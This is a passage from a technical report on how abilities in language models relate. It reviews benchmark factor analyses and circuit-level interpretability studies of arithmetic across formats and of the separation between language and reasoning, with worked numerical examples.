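In the sampling row, improving A means that every element A uses improves by the same amount, and B also uses 80% of those elements. In the mutualism row, improving A means raising A's own potential, and B gains only if B is still developing, so it would not gain in a trained model whose weights no longer change.

Adding more tests would not necessarily show which explanation is right. If every ability in the mutualism model supports every other to the same degree, all the correlations are equal, and one factor fits them perfectly. One factor also fits the correlations that a common scale or Thomson's elements would produce. To choose between the explanations, a researcher has to intervene, by overwriting parts of an AI model or by training it on one capability alone. Kearns does not regard his own results as evidence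 of causes, and he suggests experiments on circuits as a next step. The explanations could also all be partly true of the same models.

### How the choice of models changes the result

Correlations tend to be higher in samples with a wider range of model scale. If the budget in the three-weight model had a variance of 1 instead of 4, the correlation would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, even though nothing inside any model had changed. The models in Burnell and colleagues' sample ranged from 410 million to 530 billion weights, a more than thousandfold difference. A correlation from such a sample is weak evidence of how two abilities vary among the few large models a company might choose between.

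The mix of training methods in a sample can also affect these correlations. Burnell and colleagues included both base models and models tuned to follow instructions. Instruction tuning correlated at 0.44 with their reasoning factor and at −0.50 with their language modelling factor, so including tuned models probably lowered the correlation between those two factors. It was 0.22, the lowest of the three correlations between factors. Ruan and colleagues left tuned models out of their main analysis to avoid such complications, though a separate analysis of tuned models gave similar results.

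Correlations within a family can also differ sharply from correlations across families. Suppose the three models in one family, from smallest to largest, score 50, 60 and 70 on a language test and 10, 20 and 30 on a programming test. The three models in a second family, trained mostly on code, score 30, 40 and 50 on both tests. The correlation between the two tests is 1 within each family but −0.2 across all six models, because the family that is better at language is worse at programming.

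Models in the same family share most of their training recipe and differ mainly in scale, so any two scores that rise steadily with scale will correlate at close to 1. Because scale is a common cause of both scores, a near-perfect correlation within a family is poor evidence of a shared mechanism. Differences between families are more informative about which abilities can improve separately, since developers choose different data and methods.

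The reversal can also go the other way. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, reports it for HellaSwag, which tests choosing a plausible continuation, and TruthfulQA, which tests truthful answers. The two scores correlated at −0.989 within Pythia, a family of eight models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, but above 0.78 across large models from several families. Amin attributes the change of sign mainly to scale, but the second group also mixes families, and the two figures alone can't show how much that contributes. They do show that the same two tests can have a strongly negative or a strongly positive correlation, depending on which models a researcher selects.

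### Predicting a score that nobody has measured

Suppose A and B correlate at r across a sample, for whatever reason, and a new model of the same kind has a score on A but not on B. The best linear forecast puts the model r standard deviations above the mean on B for each standard deviation it is above the mean on A. The typical error is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of B. At r = 0.93, the highest correlation in Kearns's data, the error is about 37% of that standard deviation. At the average correlation, 0.64, it is about 77%, so one typical benchmark predicts another rather badly.

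Scores on several benchmarks together predict a model's score on another benchmark better than model size does. Kearns left out each of his 19 tasks in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error on the rescaled scores was 3.56 for forecasts from model size alone, 1.47 for forecasts from principal components (the method of Ruan and colleagues), and 1.16 for forecasts from Kearns's own factors.

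The last difference was not statistically significant, and much of it came from one task, working out a person's free time from a schedule. Without that task, the two averages are 0.99 and 0.89. Whether the abilities are factors or components may therefore matter little for prediction, as long as the forecast uses the other benchmarks as well as model size.

Ruan and colleagues applied the approach to harder problems. They found that some abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large models follow a smooth S-shaped curve, and that a curve fitted to models weaker than Llama 2 7B could predict them. They also report using models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent on multi-step tasks. Ten to twenty well-chosen models were enough for many such forecasts, which makes the method practical for researchers who can't train their own models.

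A good general score on one set of tests may still poorly predict results on another. In the study by Holm and colleagues, the overall Danish ranking correlated at about 0.8 with the preferences of Danish speakers, but only at about 0.5 with two mainly English leaderboards. The English comparisons covered 12 and 15 models, so the true correlations could be much higher or lower.

Forecasts are also unreliable for models trained in a way that was rare in the sample. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the smallest GPT-3 model scored −2.22 on comprehension and −0.51 on language modelling. Its instruction-tuned counterpart scored nearly the same on comprehension, −2.02, so a forecast based on comprehension would have given the two models similar language modelling scores. But the tuned model scored −4.00 on language modelling, by far the lowest of the 29 models.

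## The same sum in digits and in words

Language models that can add 44 and 22 often can't add forty-four and twenty-two, although a person who can do one can do the other. This report counts sums in digits and sums in words as two capabilities because each has its own score. They make a good test of shared mechanism because the calculation is the same and only the wording differs. Researchers can check whether a model succeeds in words when it uses the same parts that it uses for digits.

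### Two puzzles with most of their attention heads in common

In 2023, critics of circuit research often said that each circuit explained only one task. Merullo and colleagues responded by showing that the circuits for the two puzzles mentioned earlier shared 78% of their attention heads. The first puzzle is a sentence such as "Matthew and Robert had fun at school. Robert gave a ring to", which should continue with "Matthew". The second describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always ranked the right name above the wrong one in the first puzzle, but it gave the right colour in the second only 49.6% of the time. Its answer was always one of the three listed colours, so the difficulty was in choosing between them.

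To find the circuits, the researchers used a causal test called path patching. They ran the model on two versions of a prompt that call for different answers. They then ran it again on one version, but replaced the output of a single attention head with its output from the other version. They held the other heads at their original values, so any change in the model's preference was a direct effect of the replaced head. After finding the heads that affected the answer directly, they looked for the heads that affected those, working backwards through the model.

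The two circuits follow nearly the same steps. Some heads detect that a name or an object occurs twice, and later heads, called mover heads, copy a word from the prompt into the answer. The circuits differ in how the mover heads find the right word. In the name puzzle, three inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, and a "negative" mover head lowers that name's score directly. In the colour puzzle, three other heads direct the mover heads to the object the question asks about. These seven heads account for the difference, and the other 25 belong to both circuits.

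The inhibition heads were also active in the colour puzzle, but they attended to right and wrong colours alike. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head to 78.1%.

The higher accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose which colours the heads should attend to. The mover heads' behaviour is better evidence. They attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected if they respond to inhibition the same way in both puzzles.

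Not all tasks overlap this much. In a task where the model must pick a plausible end year for a war, only 4 of the circuit's 18 components also belonged to the colour circuit. The overlap between the name and colour puzzles also didn't persist in bigger models. In a preliminary analysis, the two puzzles shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even so, five of the name puzzle's top ten heads in GPT-2 XL played the same role in the colour puzzle. A bigger model has more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks may share a procedure without sharing many components.

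### Attribution patching on 44 + 22 and 44 − 22

Path patching tests one component at a time, which is practical for a few hundred attention heads but too slow for the hundreds of thousands of neurons in a larger model. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used a faster approximation called attribution patching.

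The model first reads "44 + 22 =" and "44 − 22 =" and answers both. Suppose that it answers 66 and 22. Its preference for the first answer over the second is

m = log P(66) − log P(22),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. Suppose that m is 5 on the plus prompt and −5 on the minus prompt. The researchers rescale it to

M = (m − m on the minus prompt) / (m on the plus prompt − m on the minus prompt),

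so that M is 0 on the minus prompt and 1 on the plus prompt. If something changed m from −5 to 0 while the model was reading the minus prompt, M would be 0.5.

An exact test of one neuron would run the model on the minus prompt, set the neuron to the value it takes on the plus prompt, and record how far M rises. Attribution patching estimates the rise from a gradient:

score = (value on the plus prompt − value on the minus prompt) × gradient of M.

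The gradient, taken on the minus prompt, is the change in M per unit of change in the neuron. If a neuron's value is 2.0 on the plus prompt and 0.5 on the minus prompt, and the gradient is 0.02, its score is 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.03. Switching the neuron from 0.5 to 2.0 should move the model about 3% of the way from preferring 22 to preferring 66. Scoring every neuron takes one forward pass for each prompt and one backward pass for the gradients.

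This estimate works like the product of gradients that predicted transfer, but it uses a neuron's activity instead of a weight. It can also fail when the response is curved. Hanna and colleagues point out that the gradient may be close to zero where the method measures it, even though a larger change in the component would matter a lot. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the plain method found no faithful circuit until they allowed it 1,000 edges. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs avoided this failure.

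De Varda and colleagues used the plain method, but they built the score from the model's own answers, whether right or wrong. This matters in a format where the model usually fails, because a score built from the correct answer would pick out the neurons that could have produced that answer, which may not be the ones the model used.

### What overlap predicted in 13 models

De Varda and colleagues wrote 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits, English, Spanish and Italian. Each problem had two or three numbers of two or three digits, and half required carrying. They gave 13 base models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, each problem along with one worked example in the same format. For each model and format, they averaged the scores of the MLP neurons at the last position in the prompt and took the top 1% as the circuit.

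| Format | Median accuracy | Mean overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in each circuit also belong to the other, because two circuits of equal size that share a fraction s of their neurons have a Jaccard index of s/(2 − s). Two random sets, each containing 1% of the neurons, would have an overlap of only 0.005. The English and digit circuits therefore overlap nearly thirty times as much as expected by chance, although most of each circuit is still different.

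The correlations are imprecise because there are only 13 models. The 95% interval is about 0.3 to 0.9 for English and about −0.1 to 0.8 for Italian, so the data can't show that the relationship is weaker in Italian. Model size could also explain part of the correlations, if bigger models both calculate better in words and have more overlap.

Comparing sums within the same model avoids the problem of differences in model size. For each sum in words, de Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the neurons in the digit circuit and called the total the sum's loading. Sums that the models answered correctly had higher loadings than those they got wrong. The correlation between loading and correctness was significant in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian, with median correlations of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29.

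The digit circuit is useful here mainly because models do well on digits. When de Varda and colleagues compared samples from Llama-3.1-8B with 80% of answers correct in each format, a circuit from any of the four formats predicted success in any other, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53.

They also checked the approximation by carrying out the intervention itself. While a model read the minus version of a sum, they set the whole digit circuit to its values on the plus version and measured how much of the preference for the plus answer returned. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the preference tended to return more strongly on sums the model got right, and the correlation was significant in 32 of these. Random neurons gave much weaker correlations.

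#### Failure is easier to predict than success

When a sum barely engages the digit circuit, the model almost always gets it wrong. Strong engagement makes a correct answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Given a sum written in words, such as "quarantaquattro più ventidue", a model might misread one of the numbers and still engage the right neurons. Calculation was likewise necessary but not sufficient for word problems in the three-weight model.

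Part of this asymmetry arises because the models rarely succeed. The median model gets 93% of the Italian sums wrong, so predicting failure would usually be correct even without any information about circuits. The near-zero accuracy at low loading is more informative in English, where the median model solves more than a third of the sums.

#### Comparison with the model's own uncertainty

Answer entropy is a simpler warning sign. It measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens just before it answers. It is low when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. Like loading, it requires no answer key. De Varda and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B's correctness each measure explained, alongside three other predictors.

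| Format | Loading on the digit circuit | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading did at least as well as two classifiers trained on 2,000 digit problems to recognise correct answers from the model's internal activity. But someone who only wanted to flag likely mistakes would do better to start with entropy, which also takes less computation. Loading still added some information in all three languages, and it gives some indication of where in the model the failure might lie.

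De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why overlap and success go together, or of when the relationship should break down. Their circuits are also just sets of neurons, so two formats could use the same neurons without anyone knowing what procedure those neurons carry out.

### A common core for symbols, word problems and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for the neurons that three Llama models use for one-step calculations in symbols, word problems and Python code. They used only prompts that the models answered correctly. They listed candidate neurons in each late layer with attribution patching, then reranked them with a slower, exact test.

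The overlap between the three formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, and fell as the researchers included more. This suggests a small core of common neurons surrounded by neurons that are more specific to one format. The researchers tested this by replacing the activity of all late-layer neurons outside the common set with each neuron's average over many prompts. For addition and subtraction, the model behaved almost normally when the common set came from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Replacing only the common neurons severely damaged the calculation in all three formats, whereas replacing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The tests left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so they cover only the last stage of the calculation.

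Naganna and colleagues also took calculations that a model got right as a word problem or in code but wrong in symbols, and copied the activity of the common neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that failures in one format come mostly from the wrong activity in a common circuit, and rarely from using a different circuit.

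Only some of the common neurons behaved the same way in every format. Naganna and colleagues labelled them by the patterns they respond to, such as results in a certain range or with a certain last digit. In Llama-3-8B, 54% of the neurons they could label for addition had exactly the same labels in all three formats, compared with 20–25% for the other operations. These figures are far above chance, which would give about 5% for addition and less for the others, and many of the remaining neurons shared some labels across formats.

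### Why the same circuits can look shared or separate

De Varda and colleagues found that most of each word circuit lay outside the digit circuit. Naganna and colleagues found a common core that could perform nearly all of the late-layer computation for addition and subtraction. These results are compatible because the Jaccard index weights every neuron in a circuit equally, so a small overlap can include the neurons that matter most.

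The measured overlap between two circuits depends on the unit counted. Suppose that two circuits use the same ten components, and each has 15 connections between them, but only five connections are shared. The overlap is 10/10, or 1, for components and 5/25, or 0.2, for connections, because the circuits have 25 distinct connections in total. This is why Hanna and colleagues found much more overlap between circuits in nodes than in edges. The 78% for the two puzzles counts attention heads, which are large units that can serve many purposes. A neuron is much smaller, so a figure of 0.145 for neurons doesn't mean that digits and English words have less in common than the two puzzles do.

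The measured overlap depends on the threshold for including neurons. Suppose two formats share 30 of their top 50 neurons, but only 40 of their top 200. The overlap falls from 30/70, or 0.43, to 40/360, or 0.11, although the model hasn't changed. With every neuron included, the overlap would be 1. Chance overlap also rises as more neurons are included. For two random sets that each contain a fraction p of the neurons, it is about p/(2 − p), which is 0.005 at 1% and 0.11 at 20%. An overlap of 0.11 is therefore more than twenty times chance for circuits containing 1% of the neurons, but no better than chance for circuits containing 20%.

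The size of the numbers may partly explain why the two studies' results differ. Models can do small sums fairly well in words but often fail on larger ones. Kisako and colleagues used no number above 50 and found relatively similar circuits for digits and number words, even when they counted edges. Llama-3.1-8B got 85% of those sums right in words. In the other study, which used numbers of up to three digits, most of the models' answers in words were wrong, so the average circuit for words mainly describes how a model arrives at wrong answers. That circuit is unlikely to closely match the one for correct sums in digits. Other differences, such as the method for finding circuits, could also contribute.

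The form of the answer may matter too. In every format that Naganna and colleagues tested, the answer was a single number in digits, so the last step was the same. De Varda and colleagues' worked examples probably led the models to answer in words when the question was in words. Some of the neurons that promote the word "sixty-six" must differ from those that promote "66", even if the preceding calculation is identical.

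### From overlap to cause

In all the studies, the circuits for different formats overlap by more than chance, though the amount depends on how researchers measure it. De Varda and colleagues also found that more overlap or engagement correlates with more success, but this doesn't show that the overlap causes the success.

Accuracy could also affect overlap, rather than the other way round. If a model fails to understand most of the sums in Italian, its average circuit for Italian will describe guessing and so overlap little with the digit circuit. One result supports this concern. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit drawn from digit sums that the model got right predicted success in English with a correlation of 0.38, but for a circuit drawn from sums it got wrong the correlation was −0.05. The second circuit is also less certain, because there were only 400 wrong sums against 1,600 right ones. A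 fairer comparison of overlap between formats would use only sums that the model gets right in both.

A sum's difficulty could also affect both engagement and success. A short sum without carrying may engage the digit circuit more strongly and be easier to read in words. The comparison with entropy includes measures of the model's confidence, but not the sum's length or whether it requires carrying.

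Naganna and colleagues' repairs come closer to showing a cause, because changing the activity of the common neurons improved the answers. But the copied activity came from a run that had reached the right answer. In Llama-3-8B, a simple classifier could read the answer from the model's internal activity more than half the time by layer 19 of 32, and the copied activity came from layer 16 onwards. The repair may therefore have supplied the answer itself, much as the repair in the colour puzzle gave the heads information about which colours were wrong. It does show that the model can use an answer from one format in the other. Copying activity only from layers before the answer is readable would better test whether the two formats share a calculation.

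Disabling components avoids this problem because it gives the model no information about the answer. The damage that Naganna and colleagues caused in all three formats is therefore stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than the repairs are. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) report a similar but smaller effect outside arithmetic. They used prompts with varying numbers of the letters B and C to select eight attention heads in Pythia-410M, a small open model. They then gave the model 16 short reports about, for instance, whether something was open or closed, and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other. Disabling the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

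These tests show that a model needs some of the same parts in both formats, but not that a model with more overlap would do better in words. To test that, researchers could train copies of one model to have different amounts of overlap but equal accuracy on digits, then compare their accuracy in words. None of these studies trained a model on one format to see whether the other improved, so transfer between digits and words is still an open question. It is also unclear whether one ability can be removed without the other, because overwriting a neuron's activity during a test leaves the weights unchanged, and a permanent edit to the weights can damage arithmetic even when it targets something else.

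## Language, formal, social and physical reasoning inside one model

Sums in digits and sums in words are similar tasks, so it is not very surprising that they share parts of a model. Grammar, arithmetic, everyday physics and judging how other people feel have much less in common. Three recent studies examined whether broad abilities like these rely on separate parts of a language model. All three found some separation, but their results differ on how much, and in one of them even the grammar tasks shared few parts with each other.

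### The question in neuroscience

Neuroscientists first asked this question about the brain. Their classic evidence is the double dissociation, in which one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and another shows the reverse. The second patient is needed because A might simply be harder, so that any damage affects it first. Kisako and colleagues cite a 2005 study of patients who had lost most of their grammar but could still do arithmetic, even with nested expressions. Patients who speak normally but can no longer calculate would complete the double dissociation.

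Brain scans offer a second kind of evidence. Researchers compare a person's brain activity when they read sentences with their activity when they read lists of invented words, and call the regions that respond more to sentences the language network. Other networks appear to handle formal reasoning (maths, logic and computer code) and reasoning about the physical world and other people's minds. This division is disputed. Some critics object that it relies on a type of scan too slow to follow language processing, and one experiment found that when a sentence and a sum have a similar structure, each affects how people process the other.

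One explanation for the brain's separate networks is that using only a few neurons for each task saves energy. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, point out that training a language model involves no pressure to save energy this way. If models also develop separate parts, saving energy can't be the only reason such parts form.

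### Four domains in six large models

Han and colleagues tested six instruct models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks. Eight tasks cover language, 20 formal reasoning, nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning. Each question has a near-identical twin with a different answer. For example, a rubber duck dropped in the bath floats, but an iron chain dropped in a pool sinks. Ali feels joyful after winning a competition and sad after losing it. The researchers kept only the pairs in which a model answered both questions correctly, and excluded any task where it did so for less than 60% of pairs. Guessing would get both questions right 25% of the time.

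They scored the MLP neurons by attribution patching at the last position in the prompt and took the top 0.1% as the circuit for each task, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. Two tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. This means that two circuits had about 23% of their neurons in common if their tasks were from the same domain, and about 6% if they weren't. An algorithm that sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone came close to reproducing the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

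But the separation is far from complete. Even the sets for tasks from different domains overlap about 60 times as much as two random sets of the same size, which would overlap by 0.05%.

To test whether the neurons matter, the researchers disturbed one task's top neurons while the model worked on a different task. They set each neuron to the value it would take on the current question's twin, which has a different answer. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

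| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost on the domain's other tasks | Points lost on other domains' tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The evidence is strongest for language and weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 was not statistically significant. The average loss of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies two-thirds of the same-domain pairs because it has the most tasks. If each domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1 points. Eight of the 20 formal reasoning tasks are calculations with two or three numbers that differ only in the operation, the length, and whether the numbers appear in symbols or words. This similarity probably raises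 both the overlap and the loss for that domain.

#### A weakness of the ablation

The small losses between domains may partly result from how the ablation works. Suppose the researchers ablate grammar neurons while the model decides whether a duck floats, replacing their values with those from the question about the iron chain. Because the two questions have similar grammar, a neuron that tracks grammar would keep nearly the same value. The model could therefore rely heavily on that neuron to answer the physics question and still lose no accuracy when it is ablated.

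Han and colleagues also tried two blunter methods in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, and the results largely answer this concern. They set the neurons either to zero or to their average value over many texts. Setting language neurons to their average value lowered scores by 6.2 points on other language tasks and 0.6 points in other domains. Across all four domains, this method lowered scores by 1.8 to 8.0 points within the targeted domain and 0.6 points outside it. The domains still look separate, but the losses within them are much smaller than in the main experiment. Part of the 25.9-point loss must therefore come from feeding the model misleading information, which does more harm than removing information.

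The separation also weakens as the circuits include more neurons. In the same model, disturbing the top 0.1% of neurons lowered scores by 18.3 points within domains and 2.0 points across them, with each domain counted equally. Disturbing the top 5% lowered scores by 43.0 and 16.6 points, respectively. The most important neurons for each task are fairly specific to its domain, unlike the much larger set of moderately important neurons.

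### Separate reasoning or separate topics?

Questions about physics mention objects and materials, and questions about social life mention people and feelings. The model could therefore use different neurons for them because their topics differ, even if it reasons about both in the same way. To test this, Han and colleagues compared the prompts' wording and meaning using four measures of similarity, ranging from a count of words in common to a model trained to judge whether sentences mean the same thing. Neuron overlap grouped the tasks into the four domains much better than any of these measures. Its agreement with the domains was 0.78, compared with 0.39 for the sentence model, which was the best of the four.

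Two tasks from the same domain also overlapped more than the similarity of their prompts would predict, whichever of the four similarity measures the researchers used. The same-domain effect was much smaller when they measured similarity with the sentence model (a coefficient of 0.14) than with any of the other three (0.38 to 0.47), and a better measure of meaning might reduce it further. Question format could also contribute, since seven of the nine physics tasks use the same template, with two worked examples followed by a new case, and three of the social tasks use a similar one.

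GPT-2 small, a much older model with 124 million weights, provided another check. It got both versions right for 77% of the language pairs, but for only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the three kinds of reasoning. It scored below chance on the reasoning pairs because it usually gave the same answer to both versions. Its circuits for language were separate from the rest, but its circuits for formal, physical and social reasoning were not clearly separate from each other. Han and colleagues conclude that the separation depends on a model being able to do the tasks, and that the questions alone don't produce it.

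This is good evidence that the result does not come from the test questions alone. It is weaker evidence that the neurons are specific to kinds of reasoning, because GPT-2 differs from the other models in size, age and training, and probably also represents topics less precisely. A better comparison would use a large model that understands the questions but fails at the reasoning, or tasks that require social reasoning about objects and physical reasoning about people. For example, a question about a person falling off a ladder requires physical reasoning but uses social vocabulary.

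### Grammar tasks with few connections in common

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle reached a more mixed result in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (2026; preprint 2025). They distinguish formal competence, getting the form of language right, from functional competence, using language to get something done. Han and colleagues instead use "formal" for maths and logic.

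Five of the ten tasks are formal:

- matching a verb to its subject;
- matching a pronoun to a person's gender;
- choosing between "ever" and "never";
- naming the category that a thing belongs to;
- forming the plural of an invented word, such as "trult".

The five functional tasks are the two puzzles from the previous section (one about names, one about coloured objects), remembering which box holds an object, choosing a plausible end year for a war, and matching countries to capitals. The researchers also ran the last task in reverse, from capital to country.

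The study looked for circuits, made of connections between components, in five base models with 2 to 8 billion weights. The circuit chosen for each task was the smallest that recovered at least 85% of the model's behaviour. Average circuit size ranged from 0.4% of all connections for pronouns to 4.75% for categories.

The median overlap was 0.15 between pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 between formal and functional tasks, and 0.11 between pairs of functional tasks. If the models had a single language network like the one proposed for the brain, the formal tasks would overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with the functional tasks. Grouping the tasks by overlap put the war task with the grammar tasks, and the category task with the puzzles about names, colours and boxes.

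Every functional task is presented as written text, so its circuit might have to handle some grammar. To test this, Hanna and colleagues rewrote the functional tasks with as little language as possible. For instance, the war question became "1842 < 18", which the model should continue with a number above 42. In Llama-3 8B, the only model tested this way, the overlap with the formal tasks stayed low but did not disappear. Much of what the circuits share consists of connections between MLP blocks, which appear in every circuit and at all depths of the model. But leaving these connections out lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

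#### Cross-task faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues found a clearer divide when they measured cross-task faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour on one task that remains when only another task's circuit is left intact.

Cross-task faithfulness can disagree with overlap because some connections matter much more than others. Suppose arithmetic depends on 100 connections whose effects add up, and five of them account for 60% of the total. A grammar circuit of 100 connections that shares only those five has an overlap of 5/195, or 0.03, but a cross-task faithfulness of 0.6. Another circuit of the same size might share 50 minor connections that together contribute 10%, giving it an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33, but a faithfulness of only 0.1.

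Effects do not always add up, either. If ten connections form a chain, a circuit that includes only nine of them may have a faithfulness of 0, because the missing connection blocks the signal. Conversely, a circuit that contains a different route to the same answer may perform the task with few or none of the connections in the task's own circuit.

The median cross-task faithfulness was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional tasks. Between a formal and a functional task, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Grouping the tasks by these scores put all five formal tasks together, with no functional tasks among them. The division was stronger when the researchers built circuits from whole components or from single dimensions of their outputs.

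These figures support only a modest divide between language and reasoning. A typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the model's behaviour on another formal task, so it hardly performs that task. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the formal tasks draw on a common pool of mechanisms, and that different combinations of them can solve the same task. That would be quite unlike the brain's language network, which seems to respond to all aspects of language in much the same way.

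### Arithmetic expressions without arithmetic

As described earlier, Kisako and colleagues found low cross-task faithfulness between sums and grammar. This could be simply because sums contain numbers and symbols, while grammar questions contain ordinary words. The researchers therefore added tasks that separate the form of the input from the ability required.

In one pair of tasks, the model had to spell out "2 * 1 + 3" in words, or turn the words back into symbols, without calculating the answer. If the input determined the circuit, spelling out an expression and calculating it should use similar circuits. Those circuits were not especially similar, but the circuits for calculating in digits and in words were. In Llama-3.1-8B, the spelling circuit could still calculate reasonably well when it contained 2.5% of all connections, but the researchers suspect that a circuit this large includes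 connections that spelling does not need. In Qwen3-8B, the spelling circuits did worse on other tasks when they contained only enough connections to recover 85% of the model's behaviour on spelling.

Another pair of tasks tested whether models use the same circuit to work out the structure of a sentence and of an arithmetic expression. For "6 + 2 * 5", the model had to say which part to calculate first. For sentences such as "many students study" and "students often study", it had to find the main word of the innermost phrase, which is "students" in the first and "study" in the second. The circuit for each task could not do the other task.

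This counts against a common mechanism for structure, but the models may not analyse the structure of a sum when they calculate, in which case a comparison with sentence structure reveals little about arithmetic. The circuit for calculating sums couldn't reliably find the part to calculate first, and the circuit for finding that part couldn't reliably calculate. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on memory or a collection of shortcuts instead of working through a sum step by step.

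The separation between language and arithmetic held at all three circuit sizes the researchers tried. The finer groupings were less stable. When the researchers divided the tasks into two to six groups, agreement between models averaged 0.45 to 0.63 on the adjusted Rand index. The circuit for word problems also means little, because the models answered only 11% to 37% of them correctly.

### Why the studies differ

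The three studies agree that language and formal reasoning use different parts to some extent. They differ most on whether language tasks share a mechanism with one another. Han and colleagues found ten times as much overlap between two language tasks as between a language task and a reasoning task, while Hanna and colleagues found hardly any difference. Their methods have little in common:

| | Han and colleagues | Hanna and colleagues | Kisako and colleagues |
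|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, 24–123 billion weights | Five, 2–8 billion | Five, 1.7–8 billion |
| Unit | MLP neurons at the last position | Mainly connections between components | Connections between components |
| Circuit size | Top 0.1% | Smallest that recovers 85% of behaviour | Top 2.5%, top 5%, or smallest that recovers 85% |
| Tasks | 46, in four domains | Ten, half formal and half functional | Ten, on language and arithmetic |
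| Causal test | Disturb one task's neurons during another task | Keep only one task's circuit during another task | Keep only one task's circuit during another task |

The choice of tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. Three of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks are versions of the same problem, matching words like "this" and "these" to a noun, while Hanna and colleagues used five quite different tasks. The unit of analysis and the circuit size must matter too, since Hanna and colleagues' circuits contain a much larger share of the model, including the connections that every task needs. Larger models might also separate their abilities more clearly, which would fit the weak separation in GPT-2, but Han and colleagues found no steady increase in separation between 24 and 123 billion weights. Same-domain overlap was 4.3 times cross-domain overlap in the largest model and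 5.9 times in one with 32 billion weights.

Nobody has yet run the obvious test of applying both methods to the same tasks in the same models. Until someone does, the safer conclusion is that the neurons most important for language differ from those most important for reasoning, rather than that models have a language network.

Separate neurons are also compatible with the general factor in benchmark scores, since more training can improve several abilities at once. Han and colleagues suggest that separation helps models learn, because improving one ability is less likely to disrupt another. This is a claim about transfer, which none of the three studies measured.

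### From selective damage to separate parts

In Han and colleagues' ablations, disturbing language neurons harms language and spares reasoning, and disturbing reasoning neurons does the reverse. This pattern resembles a double dissociation, but a double dissociation does not always mean that two abilities depend on separate parts.

The psychologist David Plaut made this case in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) by damaging a small artificial network that reads words by way of their meaning. Damage to one set of connections impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to another set, which cleans up partly formed meanings, impaired concrete words more, because they had richer meanings in the network and relied more on this cleanup. Yet both kinds of word used both sets of connections.

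A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that two abilities depend on the same two parts, x and y, but to different degrees:

A = 0.7x + 0.3y and B = 0.3x + 0.7y.

With x and y both at 1, both scores are 1. Switching off x lowers A to 0.3 and B to 0.7, and switching off y lowers A to 0.7 and B to 0.3. If a patient needs 0.5 to pass a test, each lesion makes the patient fail one test and pass the other. Both abilities use both parts, so the overlap is 1 when every part is counted. But a researcher who counted only the most important part for each ability would pick x for A and y for B, and report an overlap of 0.

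The same thing could happen in a language model, since Han and colleagues keep only one neuron in a thousand for each task. Their results for larger circuits suggest that it does happen to some extent, but it is less likely to explain all of their findings. Disturbing language neurons lowered scores by 20.4 points on other language tasks and 0.5 points elsewhere, so the two groups of tasks would have to use these neurons very unequally, which in practice differs little from using separate parts. For physical reasoning, where the losses were 16.0 and 4.1 points, shared parts used to different degrees are a more plausible explanation.

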